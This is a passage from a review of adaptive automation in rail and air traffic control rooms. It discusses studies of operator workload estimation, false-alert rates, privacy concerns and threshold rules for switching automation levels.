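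"More automation" is easy to define for one task in a laboratory but may have no single meaning for a whole control room. In another of the Halden studies, experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting from the simulator's records. They counted how often automatic devices acted and for how long, and subtracted the manual work in various ways. Different formulas put the scenarios in different orders, and almost any classification was possible. A plant has hundreds of automatic devices, and their activity depends on what is happening in it. A system that adjusts the level during work should therefore do so for particular tasks, where it is at least clear what raising or lowering the level means.

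### Taking over in simulated air traffic control

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied the kind of failure that Wickens and his colleagues had in mind. They had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. The students accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them on and prevented conflicts, where two aircraft would come too close to each other.

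Half of the students had a lower degree of automation, which highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude. The student had to judge which pairs would really conflict, and act. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one of the aircraft 1,000 feet higher. In both groups, the software missed the same six of the 30 conflicts without warning, and the student had to notice and step in.

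The two groups caught a similar share of the missed conflicts, but students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve them, a moderate effect. An aircraft at 510 knots covers 1.7 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the five-mile separation the students had to maintain. Students with the higher degree trusted the automation considerably more, but their workload was only slightly lower, and that difference was not statistically significant. Students with the lower degree were more involved but raised more false alarms.

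Griffiths and colleagues also examined whether an operator's state can predict a poor response to a failure. Every three minutes the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the last two ratings before each failure and compared the result with that student's average over all sessions.

When a student's workload was one point above their own average, their odds of catching the next missed conflict were 1.75 times lower. A hypothetical student who normally catches 80% of missed conflicts (odds of 4 to 1) would then catch about 70% (2.3 to 1). The odds were 1.40 times lower with an extra point of fatigue and 1.36 times higher with an extra point of trust. Engagement did not predict performance in the two groups combined.

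Differences between students were less informative. Students who were more tired than the rest caught somewhat fewer conflicts: the odds of catching one fell by a factor of 1.13 for each extra point of fatigue. Average workload and trust made no difference. These results favour a system that compares operators with themselves over one that applies the same limits to everyone.

The predictors are not yet dependable, however. In 2022 the same group tested another 102 students with the higher degree of automation. In that study, students responded more slowly as their trust rose, those who were not very tired responded faster as their fatigue rose, and workload predicted nothing. The 2025 experiment reproduced none of these results. Its students reported more fatigue and workload, which may explain some of the difference. The ratings also can't establish cause, because a stretch of heavy traffic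 could both raise a student's workload and make the next conflict harder to see.

Still, the workload result weakens the case for adjusting automation. Students missed more of the automation's mistakes when they felt busier than usual, whichever degree of automation they had, although the lumberjack effect is usually attributed to too little involvement. An adaptive system would raise the level at those moments, so operators would have to supervise more automation when they are least likely to notice its mistakes. The drop in workload would have to be large enough to make up for that, and in this experiment the higher degree of automation reduced workload only a little.

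### Varying the level as a hypothesis

Varying the automation level is appealing because a high level might be needed only at peaks. Suppose a shift has two busy hours and six quiet ones. A fixed high level leaves the controller loosely involved for all eight hours, while a controller working at a fixed low level stays involved but falls behind in the busy hours. If the level is high only when traffic is heavy, the controller gets help at the peaks and is loosely involved for two hours instead of eight. If the software is equally likely to fail at any time, the controller would then be out of touch in a quarter of failures.

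Failures may not be so evenly spread. Disruptions produce situations that the timetable doesn't cover and the software's designers did not foresee, so the software may well fail more often in the busy hours. If half of its failures happen in those two hours, the controller will still face half of them at the high level of automation.

The example also assumes that a controller's involvement changes as soon as the automation level does. The meta-analysis compared systems whose level stayed the same until they failed, and Griffiths and colleagues kept each student at one degree of automation throughout. Neither study shows whether the understanding of the situation that a controller builds up in a quiet hour of manual work lasts through the next hour of automation, or how long it takes to rebuild. If it is lost within minutes, a controller in the second busy hour is no better off than one who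 has worked at the high level all day.

A trial of an adaptive system therefore has to compare it with both a fixed high level and a fixed low level of automation, and include automation failures at quiet and busy times. It also needs a group that gets the same amount of automation at times unrelated to workload. Without that group, a good result might only mean that some manual work during a shift is useful, which a railway could schedule without measuring workload.

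## Estimating workload while the operator works

Nobody can observe mental workload directly, so a system that adjusts automation has to infer it. *Development of Human Factors toolkit to inform behavioural and cognitive research* collects 63 methods for measuring workload and seven other things commonly measured in railway simulations. The analysis of a simulator trial can wait until the session is over, but during a shift the estimate has to arrive within minutes or seconds, and obtaining it should not add much to the operator's work.

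### Asking the operator

People use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) to rate six aspects of a task after they finish it, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The score for a two-hour session will barely reflect a ten-minute platform closure, and it comes too late to help the operator during the closure. In *Measuring rail signaller workload in a highly realistic simulated environment*, Thomas-Friedrich, Schneider and colleagues (2017) used NASA-TLX and a second rating method, ASWAT, with traffic controllers in Germany. They concluded that a translation of ASWAT could measure workload in the German system.

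Single-question scales, such as the one in the London experiment, take only a second or two to answer. Boehm, Matzke and colleagues (2021) mention a driving study that obtained a rating every eight seconds, but warn that asking so often is likely to interfere with the main task (*Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*). They also point out that a rough shortcut can feel easier than a careful method but give worse results, so low workload ratings don't guarantee good performance.

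People also use the numbers differently. *A Method to Reveal Workload Weak-Resilience-Signals at a Rail Control Post* (Siegel and Schraagen, 2014) proposes correcting for this by asking each controller how they would rate a normal quiet hour and a normal rush hour. A linear formula then rescales their ratings so that the quiet hour scores 2 and the rush hour 5. If a controller rates the quiet hour 1 and the rush hour 3, the formula turns a rating of 2 into 3.5. This makes ratings comparable between colleagues, but it assumes that the same rush hour is equally demanding for all of them. An experienced controller may actually find it easier, and the correction removes that difference.

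Ratings are probably also missing when they matter most, because a controller with two telephones ringing will ignore the prompt. A system could treat an unanswered prompt as a sign of overload, but the controller may just be away from the desk.

### Counting traffic

Software can count trains or aircraft without any input from the operator, and can forecast the count from timetables and flight plans. But the count is a crude measure of workload. Ten punctual trains, each with its own platform, may need no decisions, while three late trains heading for the same junction need several.

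Pang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried to capture such interactions in *Air traffic controller workload level prediction using conformalized dynamical graph learning*. Retired air traffic controllers handled three simulated scenarios of traffic approaching Phoenix and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The researchers trained a model to predict the ratings from the traffic. Its predictions improved when the inputs included how close aircraft came to each other as well as how many there were. They improved further when the model used the layout of the aircraft, represented as a network, instead of hand-picked summary measures of complexity.

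The model can output a range of workload levels, such as "4 or 5", when the data don't support a single one. A wide range is a reason to leave the automation level unchanged. However, a model trained on ratings inherits their weaknesses. And because its inputs describe only the traffic, it gives the same estimate for a rested controller as for one at the end of a night shift.

### The Infrabel predictor

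Logs of what operators do at their workstations contain information about both the traffic and the person handling it. Infrabel's control rooms in Belgium log more than five million tasks a month. *Explainable predictions for real-time employee workload management in railway control rooms* (Sobrie, Verschelde and Roets) uses the traffic controllers' data for February 2022 to predict the work at each workstation in 15-minute intervals.

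The researchers divided the work into six categories. In four of them, more than 40% of intervals contained no work. Whether a telephone call comes may depend on different factors from how long it lasts, so they used a separate model for each.

The first model is a neural network that carries information forward through a sequence. It uses the past four intervals to predict whether each category will contain any work in each of the next four. It excludes the opening of signals because that occurs in almost every interval. The second model combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It predicts how many seconds of work there will be in the categories that the first model selects. The inputs include the controller's experience and training, the use of automation, the number of trains, delays, the current workload in each category, and characteristics of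 the controller's work partner.

| Category of work | Intervals with none | First model: AUC, next 15 minutes | Second model: typical error | Second model: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening signals for trains | 0.7% | not used | 18 s | 0.73 |
| Changing tracks or platforms to reduce delays | 40.7% | 0.73 | 44 s | 0.42 |
| Changing the automation | 16.3% | 0.84 | 19 s | 0.56 |
| Safety interventions | 78.2% | 0.82 | 9 s | 0.41 |
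| Telephone calls with drivers | 60.6% | 0.78 | 66 s | 0.42 |
| Recording reasons for delays | 48.7% | 0.71 | 56 s | 0.28 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a model separates two groups. Given one interval with safety interventions and one without, the model scores the first higher 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all categories and all four future intervals, the AUC lies between 0.71 and 0.86, and it is no worse an hour ahead than 15 minutes ahead. The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight. For telephone calls, it is about 7% of the interval. The rank correlation measures how well the model orders intervals from least to most work, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation to the true order. By this measure, the model predicts the routine opening of signals well and the paperwork on delays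 poorly.

The models predict seconds of logged work, so these figures don't measure how accurately they detect overload. The study did not compare the predictions with what controllers experienced. A minute on the telephone about a person on the track presumably demands more of a controller's attention than a minute spent recording why a train was late.

Use of automation was the strongest predictor of overall workload. Sobrie and colleagues explain that controllers switch to automatic route setting in simple, quiet situations, which then reduces their work further. Heavy use of automation is therefore both a cause of low workload and a sign that the controller expects a calm period.

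This would cause trouble if the predictor set the automation level. Suppose an adaptive system raises the level because a controller is overloaded. A model trained on the old data would predict a low workload from the increase and recommend giving the tasks back to the controller. Developers would have to retrain it on data from periods when the system, not the controller, set the level.

So far the predictor only informs people. A dashboard shows the traffic supervisor the layout of the control room, with overloaded and underloaded workstations marked, and how much each input contributed to each prediction. In the 2024 version of the work, Sobrie and colleagues compared many machine learning models and got the best results from LightGBM, another method based on decision trees.

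Intervals of 15 minutes suit a supervisor deciding whether to send a colleague to help, but they hide short peaks. A controller who works nonstop for three minutes and then has nothing to do for twelve is busy 20% of the time, so the interval looks quiet.

Logs also don't record thinking or watching. The category for opening signals is meant to represent monitoring, but a controller who studies the screen for five minutes to work out which train should wait produces no entry until they act. This omission matters most at the lower limit of workload, because an attentive controller on a quiet night and one whose mind has wandered produce the same log.

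### Workload signals at a Dutch control post

At the rail control post in Zwolle, Siegel and Schraagen (2014), in *Measuring Workload Weak Resilience Signals at a Rail Control Post*, compared logs with ratings from the people doing the work. They took measurements for one working week before a reorganization and one week during it, and 44 traffic controllers took part. Every five minutes, a blinking rectangle on the screen asked the controller for a rating on the nine-point scale. For the same five minutes, the researchers calculated an index of load from the control system's data:

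load index = (1 + task switching) × (monitoring + planning + manual actions + telephone)

Each of the five terms runs from 0 to 1, so the index runs from 0 to 8. The telephone term is the share of time spent talking, and the others are counts divided by the highest count in the test period. For example, a controller might score 0.5 for monitoring, 0.2 for planning, 0.4 for manual actions and 0.6 for three minutes on the telephone, which add up to 1.7. If the controller also switches tasks half as often as the maximum, the index is 1.5 × 1.7, or 2.55.

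The log doesn't measure monitoring directly, so Siegel and Schraagen assumed that monitoring rises with the number of automated actions. They acknowledge that a controller can ignore those actions.

They then looked at stretches in which a controller's rating rose above its normal level and later returned to it. For each stretch, they added up the ratings and the index over time. The two totals correlated at 0.90 in the first week and 0.88 in the second. But both totals grow with the length of the stretch, and lengths varied a great deal. A long disruption gets a high total on both measures even if the ratings and the index don't rise and fall together within it. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that the index could replace the ratings from one five-minute period to the next.

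The cases where the two measures disagreed are more informative. Siegel and Schraagen divided the total of the ratings by the total of the index and looked for long periods when this ratio was unusually high, meaning that the work felt heavier than the index indicated. They found two, lasting 195 and 350 minutes, both at the same workstation in the second week. In both, the controller was mainly shunting rolling stock that three train companies had not planned for. Neither controller was close to overload, but the ratio drew attention to a persistent burden that the index understated.

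Another weakness of the index is that it gives all four kinds of work the same weight, which evidently undervalues planning. The reorganization created a planner's post with no monitoring or manual actions and few calls. The planner's ratings were similar to those of colleagues, but the index was much lower, so the average ratio of rating to index was 11.8, compared with 6.2 for the rest of the team.

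A follow-up field study is consistent with this. In the master's thesis *Comparison of real-time relative workload measurements in rail signallers*, van Broekhoven (2016) examined three cases using ratings, skin measurements and observation. Logged calls, manual actions and task switching distinguished between levels of workload, but the logged measures of monitoring and planning did not. Three cases are very few, but it is plausible that monitoring and planning are the hardest to detect from a log because they are the most mental activities.

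### Predicting workload from behaviour

Slow responses can come from too much work or too little, and fatigue makes behaviour even harder to interpret. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) describes an experiment in which professional train drivers worked simulated eight-hour shifts. Moderately tired drivers did too much, such as braking more than necessary, while extremely tired drivers left out actions. A system that counts actions might estimate a higher workload for the moderately tired drivers than for the extremely tired ones, although the task was the same.

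A secondary task, like the one Young and Stanton gave their drivers, is a clearer guide to workload. Boehm and colleagues asked 46 participants to manage a fleet of three, five or seven simulated drones. The drones used fuel constantly, and participants had to check their levels, refuel those that were low and avoid crashes. Participants also wore a small buzzer on the shoulder that vibrated every three to five seconds, and pressed a pedal when they felt it. Their responses to the buzzer were slower when they managed more drones, as expected if response time reflects workload.

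To make the buzzer unnecessary, the researchers tried to predict response times from the state of the fleet and the participant's actions in the preceding three seconds. They tested each model on people whose data had not been used to build it. Knowing only that a participant had checked or refuelled a drone helped little. The fuel level of the whole fleet, with extra weight for the emptiest drones, was a better predictor, as was the number of checks on drones low on fuel. The number of attempts to refuel too early also helped, perhaps because people make them when they have lost track. A typical change in any of these three measures slowed responses about as much as adding two drones.

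The same predictors were also better than simple events at forecasting crashes in the next five seconds. But they failed to predict missed responses, which may be the more serious sign of overload. The researchers excluded up to seven participants a day for missing too many buzzes, and some of these may have been the most overloaded people in the study.

This method is attractive for control rooms because it needs intrusive measurements only during development. A railway could have controllers respond to a buzzer in a simulator for a few days, then estimate workload during real shifts from the traffic and the log. Instead of fuel levels, the model might use the number of trains that still need a decision, weighted by how soon they need it.

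### Signals from the heart, skin and eyes

An advantage of bodily signals is that they can be measured even when the operator does nothing. Heart rate variability, the slight variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to fall under mental load. Fowler tested this measure on 20 university students and staff, who wore a chest strap while routing trains in a signalling simulator. Participants with higher average workload ratings tended to have lower average variability, and the correlation was strong, but this does not show that one person's variability falls as they handle more trains. The strap also calculated each value from the last 300 heartbeats, or four minutes of data at 75 beats a minute, so a sudden peak in workload would show up late.

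At Zwolle, heart rate variability was lower during 83% of the stretches of raised workload in the first week. However, Siegel and Schraagen compared the average during each stretch with the higher of the values at its start and end, which made a drop easier to find. Even if variability only fluctuated at random, at least one of those two values would be above the average about three times out of four.

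Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, reacts within seconds. Fowler expected it to peak during telephone calls, but it didn't. In the 30 seconds before each peak, Fowler found moments when participants realised they had made an error, were unsure what to do or were short of time. A log cannot record any of these directly, so skin conductance might add new information. But almost any 30 seconds of a busy task contain some uncertainty, and Fowler chose this explanation after seeing the peaks, so it needs testing on new data. Seven of the 19 participants with usable recordings showed no skin response large enough to analyse.

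Pupils widen with mental effort, and a camera can measure them without touching the operator. Pupils also respond to light, and Boehm and colleagues warn that changes in lighting make remote measurements noisy. Gaze direction is the only one of these signals that is directly relevant to silent monitoring. It can show that a controller has not looked at a junction for ten minutes, but it can't show whether a controller who did look was thinking about something else.

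### Brain signals and the problem of transfer

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In the 1990s, some researchers expected that brain function would soon be measured routinely at work, and laboratory experiments have since used EEG to switch automation on and off. Boehm and colleagues also cite a comparison of three measures during driving. Differences in workload accounted for 95% of the relevant variation in people's ratings, 76% in responses to a buzzer and 33% in a brain response. The ratings were the cheapest and most sensitive measure, but also the slowest.

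A model trained to estimate workload from one person's brain activity can fail on someone else's. *ProtoGIB-Workload* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to reduce this problem. The method looks for patterns of connection between brain areas that different people share at the same workload, and discards those that identify the individual. It ranked first against 12 other methods on all three sets of recordings tested.

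| Recordings | Levels to distinguish | Correct by guessing | Correct for a person in the training data | Correct for a new person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 people, resting or multitasking | 2 | 50% | 96% | 81% |
| 36 people, resting or doing mental arithmetic | 2 | 50% | 88% | 75% |
| 8 air traffic controllers, from rest to emergency | 5 | 20% | 82% | 29% |

The study in the last row is the closest to a control room. For a controller whose data it had not learned from, the best method available was only slightly better than guessing. Eight people are very few to learn from, and five levels are harder to tell apart than two, so a larger study with fewer levels would probably do better. The 82% also needs some caution, because each level of workload was a different scenario. The model learned from the earlier part of each controller's recordings and then had to recognise the scenarios in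 the last tenth, so some of its success may have come from recognising what the controller was looking at or doing.

Pušica, Mijović and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types*, reviewed the field and found that the best models were significantly less accurate in multitasking studies that graded workload by the amount of work. This is a problem for control rooms, where operators rarely do one thing at a time. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) tested a model on wearable-sensor signals from 21 people, leaving each person out of the training data in turn. Its balanced accuracy in recognising effort, which counts high and low effort equally, averaged 0.72 but ranged across individuals from 0.35, which is worse than chance, to 0.99. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether the system will work for a particular operator.

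Transferring estimates from one day to another is also difficult. Shama, Emmanouilidou and Tashev (2026), in *Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models and Interpretability for BCIs*, recorded the EEG of 30 people, most of them inexperienced, who practised in a flight simulator over five consecutive days. They used large models already trained on other people's EEG, hoping these would transfer better. For new people, the models' best estimates correlated at about 0.29 with a cognitive load score that the training system calculated from difficulty, skill and performance. A conventional method based on the strength of different brain waves reached 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in the score.

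Over the five days, the average load score fell from 0.90 to 0.64 as people learned. An upper limit set on the first day would hardly ever trigger on the fifth. This is acceptable only if the risk of errors fell as much as the score, which a railway can't assume. Professional controllers learn more slowly than beginners, but a new timetable or workstation could temporarily make them beginners again.

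The obvious remedy is to calibrate the model for each person. *CDBG* (2026), another attempt to avoid calibration, notes that methods for adapting a model to a new person need data from that person. In a control room, this means recording every controller at known levels of workload, probably in a simulator, and repeating the recordings as their skills and the equipment change. Calibration would at least allow comparison with the operator's own normal state, which the results of Griffiths and colleagues support.

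The equipment is becoming easier to wear. *Assessing Region-Level EEG Contributions to Cognitive Workload Prediction* (Wong, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of electrodes across several public datasets. For people not in the training data, electrodes at the front of the head ranked above the full set, which suggests that a headband might replace a cap. *A Feasibility Study of Using an In-Ear EEG System* reports accuracies above 70% in distinguishing low from high workload during mental arithmetic and finger tapping. A controller might well agree to wear either device for a whole shift, but neither result comes from work as varied as handling a disruption.

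### False alerts when overload is rare

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if overload is rare. Suppose a detector flags 85% of overloaded intervals (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 85% of other intervals unflagged (its specificity). If 5% of all intervals are overloaded, about 77% of its alerts will be false.

In 2,000 intervals, the controller is overloaded in 100, and the detector flags 85 of these. It also flags 15% of the other 1,900, which is 285. Of 370 alerts, only 85 are right, or about 23%. In general:

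share of alerts that are right = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

With 15-minute intervals, an eight-hour shift would have about six alerts, four or five of them false. 85% is optimistic for an operator whose data wasn't used to train the model. If both figures were 72%, close to the average for effort in *Synheart Capacity*, only 12% of alerts would be correct.

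Raising the sensitivity to 98% adds only 13 correct alerts and brings the share of alerts that are correct to 26%. Raising the specificity to 98% instead cuts false alerts from 285 to 38 and brings that share to 69%. Where overload is rare, developers should therefore work mainly on avoiding false alerts, even if that means missing some cases of overload.

Requiring two alerts in a row can also reduce false alerts. If the errors were independent, a false alert would occur twice in a row only about 2% of the time. In practice, the same misleading signal often persists, for instance because a controller has naturally low heart rate variability, so the gain would be smaller. The second alert also comes an interval later, when the platform closure may be at its worst. Combining two sources, such as the log and heart data, avoids this delay and makes shared errors less likely.

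The harm from a false overload alert depends on the response to it. A supervisor who sees a workstation turn red can look over at the controller and ignore the alert if it is wrong, but may stop checking after enough false alerts. An adaptive system would take work away from a controller who was coping, which could push them towards underload. Underload is common on night shifts, and alerts are more reliable when the condition they detect is more common. If 40% of intervals were underloaded, 79% of underload alerts from a detector with the original 85% figures would be right.

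### Consent and privacy

At Zwolle, all 44 controllers gave ratings, but only 39% agreed to wear a heart sensor. The university's ethics committee had asked for written consent, but the researchers replaced it with oral consent at the request of the post's management. The low figure suggests that controllers did feel free to refuse. The heart data therefore came from volunteers, who may differ from their colleagues, and a system that depended on such a sensor would have had no input for most of the staff.

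In interviews and a survey, Fowler asked railway staff about wearing such devices at work. They considered a wrist strap the most suitable because it would distract them least. Trust was a bigger obstacle than comfort, especially if the data carried their names. Some suspected that the data would not stay private and worried about misuse. Fowler suggests that tangible improvements to operations could build trust, and reports that the industry had agreed to use the measures to assess workload, not staff performance.

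It is hard to keep measuring workload separate from judging ability. If a record shows that one controller is overloaded by traffic that others handle easily, a manager could read it as a judgement of that controller's ability. Siegel and Schraagen wanted their software to show all levels of the organization in real time how staff were doing, so that management would take workload as seriously as technical problems. But controllers who know that managers can see their ratings have a reason to lower them to look capable or raise them to get help, and either change makes the estimates less accurate.

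Logs raise the same concerns, but less visibly. A controller can decline to wear a chest strap, but doing the job always leaves a log. The Infrabel predictor also uses the experience and training of each controller and their partner. Because these data already exist for running the railway, it is easy to start using them for something else without asking anyone.

A workload estimate is needed for only a few minutes to adjust automation, so a railway could process it at the workstation, show it to the controller and delete it at the end of the shift. This would answer many of the objections, but the railway would then have no record to check how many alerts had been false.

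## Rules for when to change the level

Even with a perfect workload estimate, the software needs a rule for when to step in. The rule consists of a trigger and usually a threshold that the trigger has to cross. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) sorted triggers by the source of the signal: the operator, the technical system, the environment, the task or mission, or the time and place. In a control room, how early a trigger acts matters more than its source. Grouped by how early they act, the four main kinds of trigger are events, the operator's performance, the operator's measured state, and forecasts.

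### What each kind of trigger catches

An event trigger changes the automation level when an event on a prepared list occurs. It doesn't require measuring workload, because the designer assumes that these events will raise it. On a railway, the trigger could be a controller placing reminders around a closed platform, and the software could then take over the unaffected lines before a backlog forms. But the software would also take over when the controller had time to spare, and it would not respond to an overload that built up from twenty small delays if none of them were on the list.

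Some event triggers depend on the time left to act. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* gives the example of an approaching aircraft that the crew has not identified by the time it reaches a set distance from the ship. The railway equivalent would be a train two minutes from a signal with no route set. Such a trigger is designed to act late, to catch something the operator has overlooked, whether or not they are busy.

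Performance triggers change the automation level when operators react slowly, make errors or leave work unfinished. They tend to act late because, as in de Waard's model, people first compensate for rising demand by trying harder. The data are also sparse. In the naval work, operators had few events to respond to and their reaction times varied widely, so the researchers combined reaction times with the number of contacts (ships and aircraft) that the operator and the software had assessed differently. An adaptive system that relied mainly on these measures improved performance under high workload compared with a non-adaptive one. Rated workload and trust stayed the same.

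Performance measures can reveal problems that workload ratings miss. Eight officers and assistants of the Royal Netherlands Navy worked through simulated missions, some with more ambiguous contacts than others. In the harder missions they responded more slowly and left more contacts waiting for identification, but they rated their workload no higher. According to the researchers, they kept the work comfortable by watching a smaller area around the ship. One participant admitted that his rating should have been at the maximum for much of the time because he had not finished the work, so a system that relied on ratings would not have adjusted the automation for him.

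The best result for a performance trigger comes from Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), who had people supervise several unmanned vehicles in a simulated reconnaissance mission. A target-recognition aid came on only when a participant's accuracy at noticing changes on the display fell below a threshold. Participants noticed more changes and reported less workload than when the aid was always on or absent.

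Measures of an operator's state, such as heart or brain activity, can show extra effort before performance drops. However, the body reacts only after workload has risen, and an operator who is working hard may be coping well. These measures are also subject to the estimation errors that make false alerts so common.

Only a forecast can trigger a change before the workload rises. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes an assistant for military helicopter crews that adapts its support to their current and future tasks and workload. A railway could use the timetable and current delays to predict that three late trains will meet at a junction at 8:20, and raise the automation level at 8:15 to relieve the controller. A timetable can't predict a platform closure, but once a platform closes, software can calculate how many trains will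 need a new one and when.

Even simple counts can help forecast workload when the differences are large. In another experiment in the naval chapter, 18 students monitored 9, 19 or 34 ships and aircraft, of which 1, 7 or 16 behaved in a hostile way. Rated workload rose significantly at each step. Ordinary variation in a control room is much smaller, so a count alone would probably predict workload less well there.

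### A minute-by-minute example

A rule can switch too often even when the trigger is accurate. The table shows an invented workload index, from 0 to 100, during a 20-minute disruption. "On" means the software has taken over some of the controller's trains. For now, the index measures traffic demand, so the software's help doesn't change it.

The first rule gives help whenever the index is above 70. The second does the same, but keeps the help on for at least five minutes each time. Under the third, the software takes over the trains when the index reaches 75 and hands them back when the index has fallen to 55.

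| Minute | Index | Single threshold at 70 | Threshold at 70, five-minute minimum | Take over at 75, hand back at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 58 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 66 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 71 | On | On | – |
| 5 | 68 | – | On | – |
| 6 | 73 | On | On | – |
| 7 | 69 | – | On | – |
| 8 | 76 | On | On | On |
| 9 | 84 | On | On | On |
| 10 | 88 | On | On | On |
| 11 | 81 | On | On | On |
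| 12 | 74 | On | On | On |
| 13 | 69 | – | – | On |
| 14 | 72 | On | On | On |
| 15 | 67 | – | On | On |
| 16 | 71 | On | On | On |
| 17 | 64 | – | On | On |
| 18 | 58 | – | On | On |
| 19 | 53 | – | – | – |
| 20 | 49 | – | – | – |
| **Switches** | | **10** | **4** | **2** |

With the single threshold, control of the trains switches between the controller and the automation ten times, and each time the controller has to work out who is responsible for what. The minimum holding time reduces the switches to four, and the pair of thresholds reduces them to two. But with the pair, the controller gets no help in minutes 4 and 6, when the index is slightly above 70, and still gets help in minutes 17 and 18, when the controller could probably manage without it.

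Adding a holding time to the pair would change nothing in this example, but it protects against bad readings. If a sensor fault produced a value of 50 in minute 10, software using only the pair would return the trains at the peak and take them away again a minute later. With a minimum holding time of five minutes, it would ignore the fault.

Suppose next that the estimate arrives four minutes late, which is about the length of data behind each heart rate variability value in Fowler's signalling experiment. The index reaches 75 in minute 8, but the software doesn't receive that value until minute 12, when the four worst minutes are over. The software also hands the trains back late, in minute 23, four minutes after the index has fallen below 55. Lowering the takeover threshold to 70 would bring the help forward to minute 8, but the software would then also take over on days when the index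 peaks at 71.

If the index measures the controller's own workload, as brain signals are meant to, the help itself lowers it. Suppose the index would stay at 80 without help, and the help takes off 30 points. The index drops to 50, so the software hands the trains back, the index returns to 80, and the software takes them again, all with no change in the traffic. With the pair of thresholds, this cycle can occur when:

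75 ≤ index without help ≤ 55 + reduction from the help

If the help lowers the workload score by less than 20 points, no value meets both conditions. The gap between the thresholds should therefore be larger than the effect of the help. A holding time only slows the cycle.

Frequent switching can increase operators' workload even when each switch is justified. *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which control of a tracking task alternated between person and machine at fixed intervals. More frequent switching improved performance but also raised workload ratings.

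### Adding a lower limit

A rule against underload can use a second pair of thresholds. In the same example, if the index stays at or below 25 for ten minutes, the software gives the controller some trains to route by hand. If the index then reaches 45, the software resumes routing those trains. The wait can be longer than for overload because a few more dull minutes do little harm, while an overloaded controller's backlog grows every minute.

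The same cycle can occur here. If the extra trains add 15 points, an index of 24 rises to 39 and the arrangement is stable. If they add 25, the index rises to 49 and the software immediately takes the trains back. The rule should also use the forecast, since 7:50 is a bad time to give a controller extra work if the morning peak starts at 8:00.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system with upper and lower workload limits, built for a simulation in which 24 US Army aviators handled four tasks at once. The researchers had modelled the workload of all 192 possible combinations of task states. The software used these values to calculate workload over the last 10 seconds and project it 5 seconds ahead. When workload rose above the upper limit, the software picked the task whose automation was expected to reduce workload the most.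 When workload fell below the lower limit, it picked a task to return to the aviator. The researchers used a model because they considered it not yet feasible to base such decisions on noisy bodily signals. The software could project workload because it had the simulation's script, but a control room has no script of upcoming events.

Fixed limits may also be wrong for part of a shift if fatigue narrows the comfort zone, as in the Belgian model.

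### Where thresholds come from

The numbers in the example are arbitrary, and those in real systems often have little more basis. IJtsma and colleagues found that discussions of adaptive systems focus on the type of trigger, and that few researchers explain how they set the threshold. Some compared the trigger with periods that operators had rated as demanding, and others ran a baseline experiment first. Rusnock and Geiger (2016), in *Designing adaptive systems*, likewise note that researchers have paid less attention to when to automate than to what, how and how much to automate.

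Rules for changing the level could start from the naval chapter's rule of thumb that people should not be occupied for more than 70 to 80% of the available time. In the simple queueing model, when the operator is busy 75% of the time, a new task waits on average three times as long as the average task takes. That wait may be acceptable for announcements but too long for routes, so the threshold should depend on the type of task.

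The threshold can affect situation awareness as well as workload. In simulations, Rusnock and Geiger (2013), in *The Impact Of Adaptive Automation Invoking Thresholds On Cognitive Workload*, found that the relationship between the two depended on the threshold and on how demanding the task was. A threshold chosen only for its effect on workload could therefore be a poor choice for situation awareness.

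### Air traffic control aids switched on by brain activity

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested a measured-state trigger in a realistic simulator in Toulouse. Twelve student air traffic controllers near the end of three years' training each handled two comparable 15-minute scenarios, with five minutes each of easy traffic, transition and hard traffic. In one scenario, a workload index based on the student's EEG could switch on a set of aids. In the other, the researchers recorded the index but kept the aids off. The order varied between students.

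The index combined slow brain waves at the front of the head with faster ones further back, averaged over 30 seconds. The researchers and air traffic controllers chose this period to keep the index responsive without switching the aids too often. Before the test, each student handled three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic, and the researchers set the student's threshold where it best separated the two. The thresholds correctly classified about 75% of the data from these calibration runs.

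This method treats a missed overload and a false alert as equally bad, and the calibration contained as much hard traffic as easy. On a normal shift, where overload is much rarer, the same threshold would produce mostly false alerts.

When the index exceeded the threshold, the display showed only critical alarms, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, made collision alerts more conspicuous and hid aircraft not relevant to the sector. These adaptations change how the student receives information but do not automate any decisions.

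| Comparison | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the aids, hard and easy traffic | More in hard traffic | 0.04 |
| EEG index in hard traffic, aids available or not | Lower with aids | 0.04 |
| EEG index in easy traffic, aids available or not | No clear difference | 0.95 |
| Reaction times, aids available or not | Shorter with aids | 0.045 |
| NASA-TLX workload rating, aids available or not | Lower with aids, not significant | 0.068 |

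Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Aricò and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their discussion that the ratings confirmed the reduction in workload. The ratings do point in that direction, and they covered the whole scenario, including the easy part, where the aids should have made little difference. But the evidence is fragile, because the study had 12 students and three of the results were just under 0.05.

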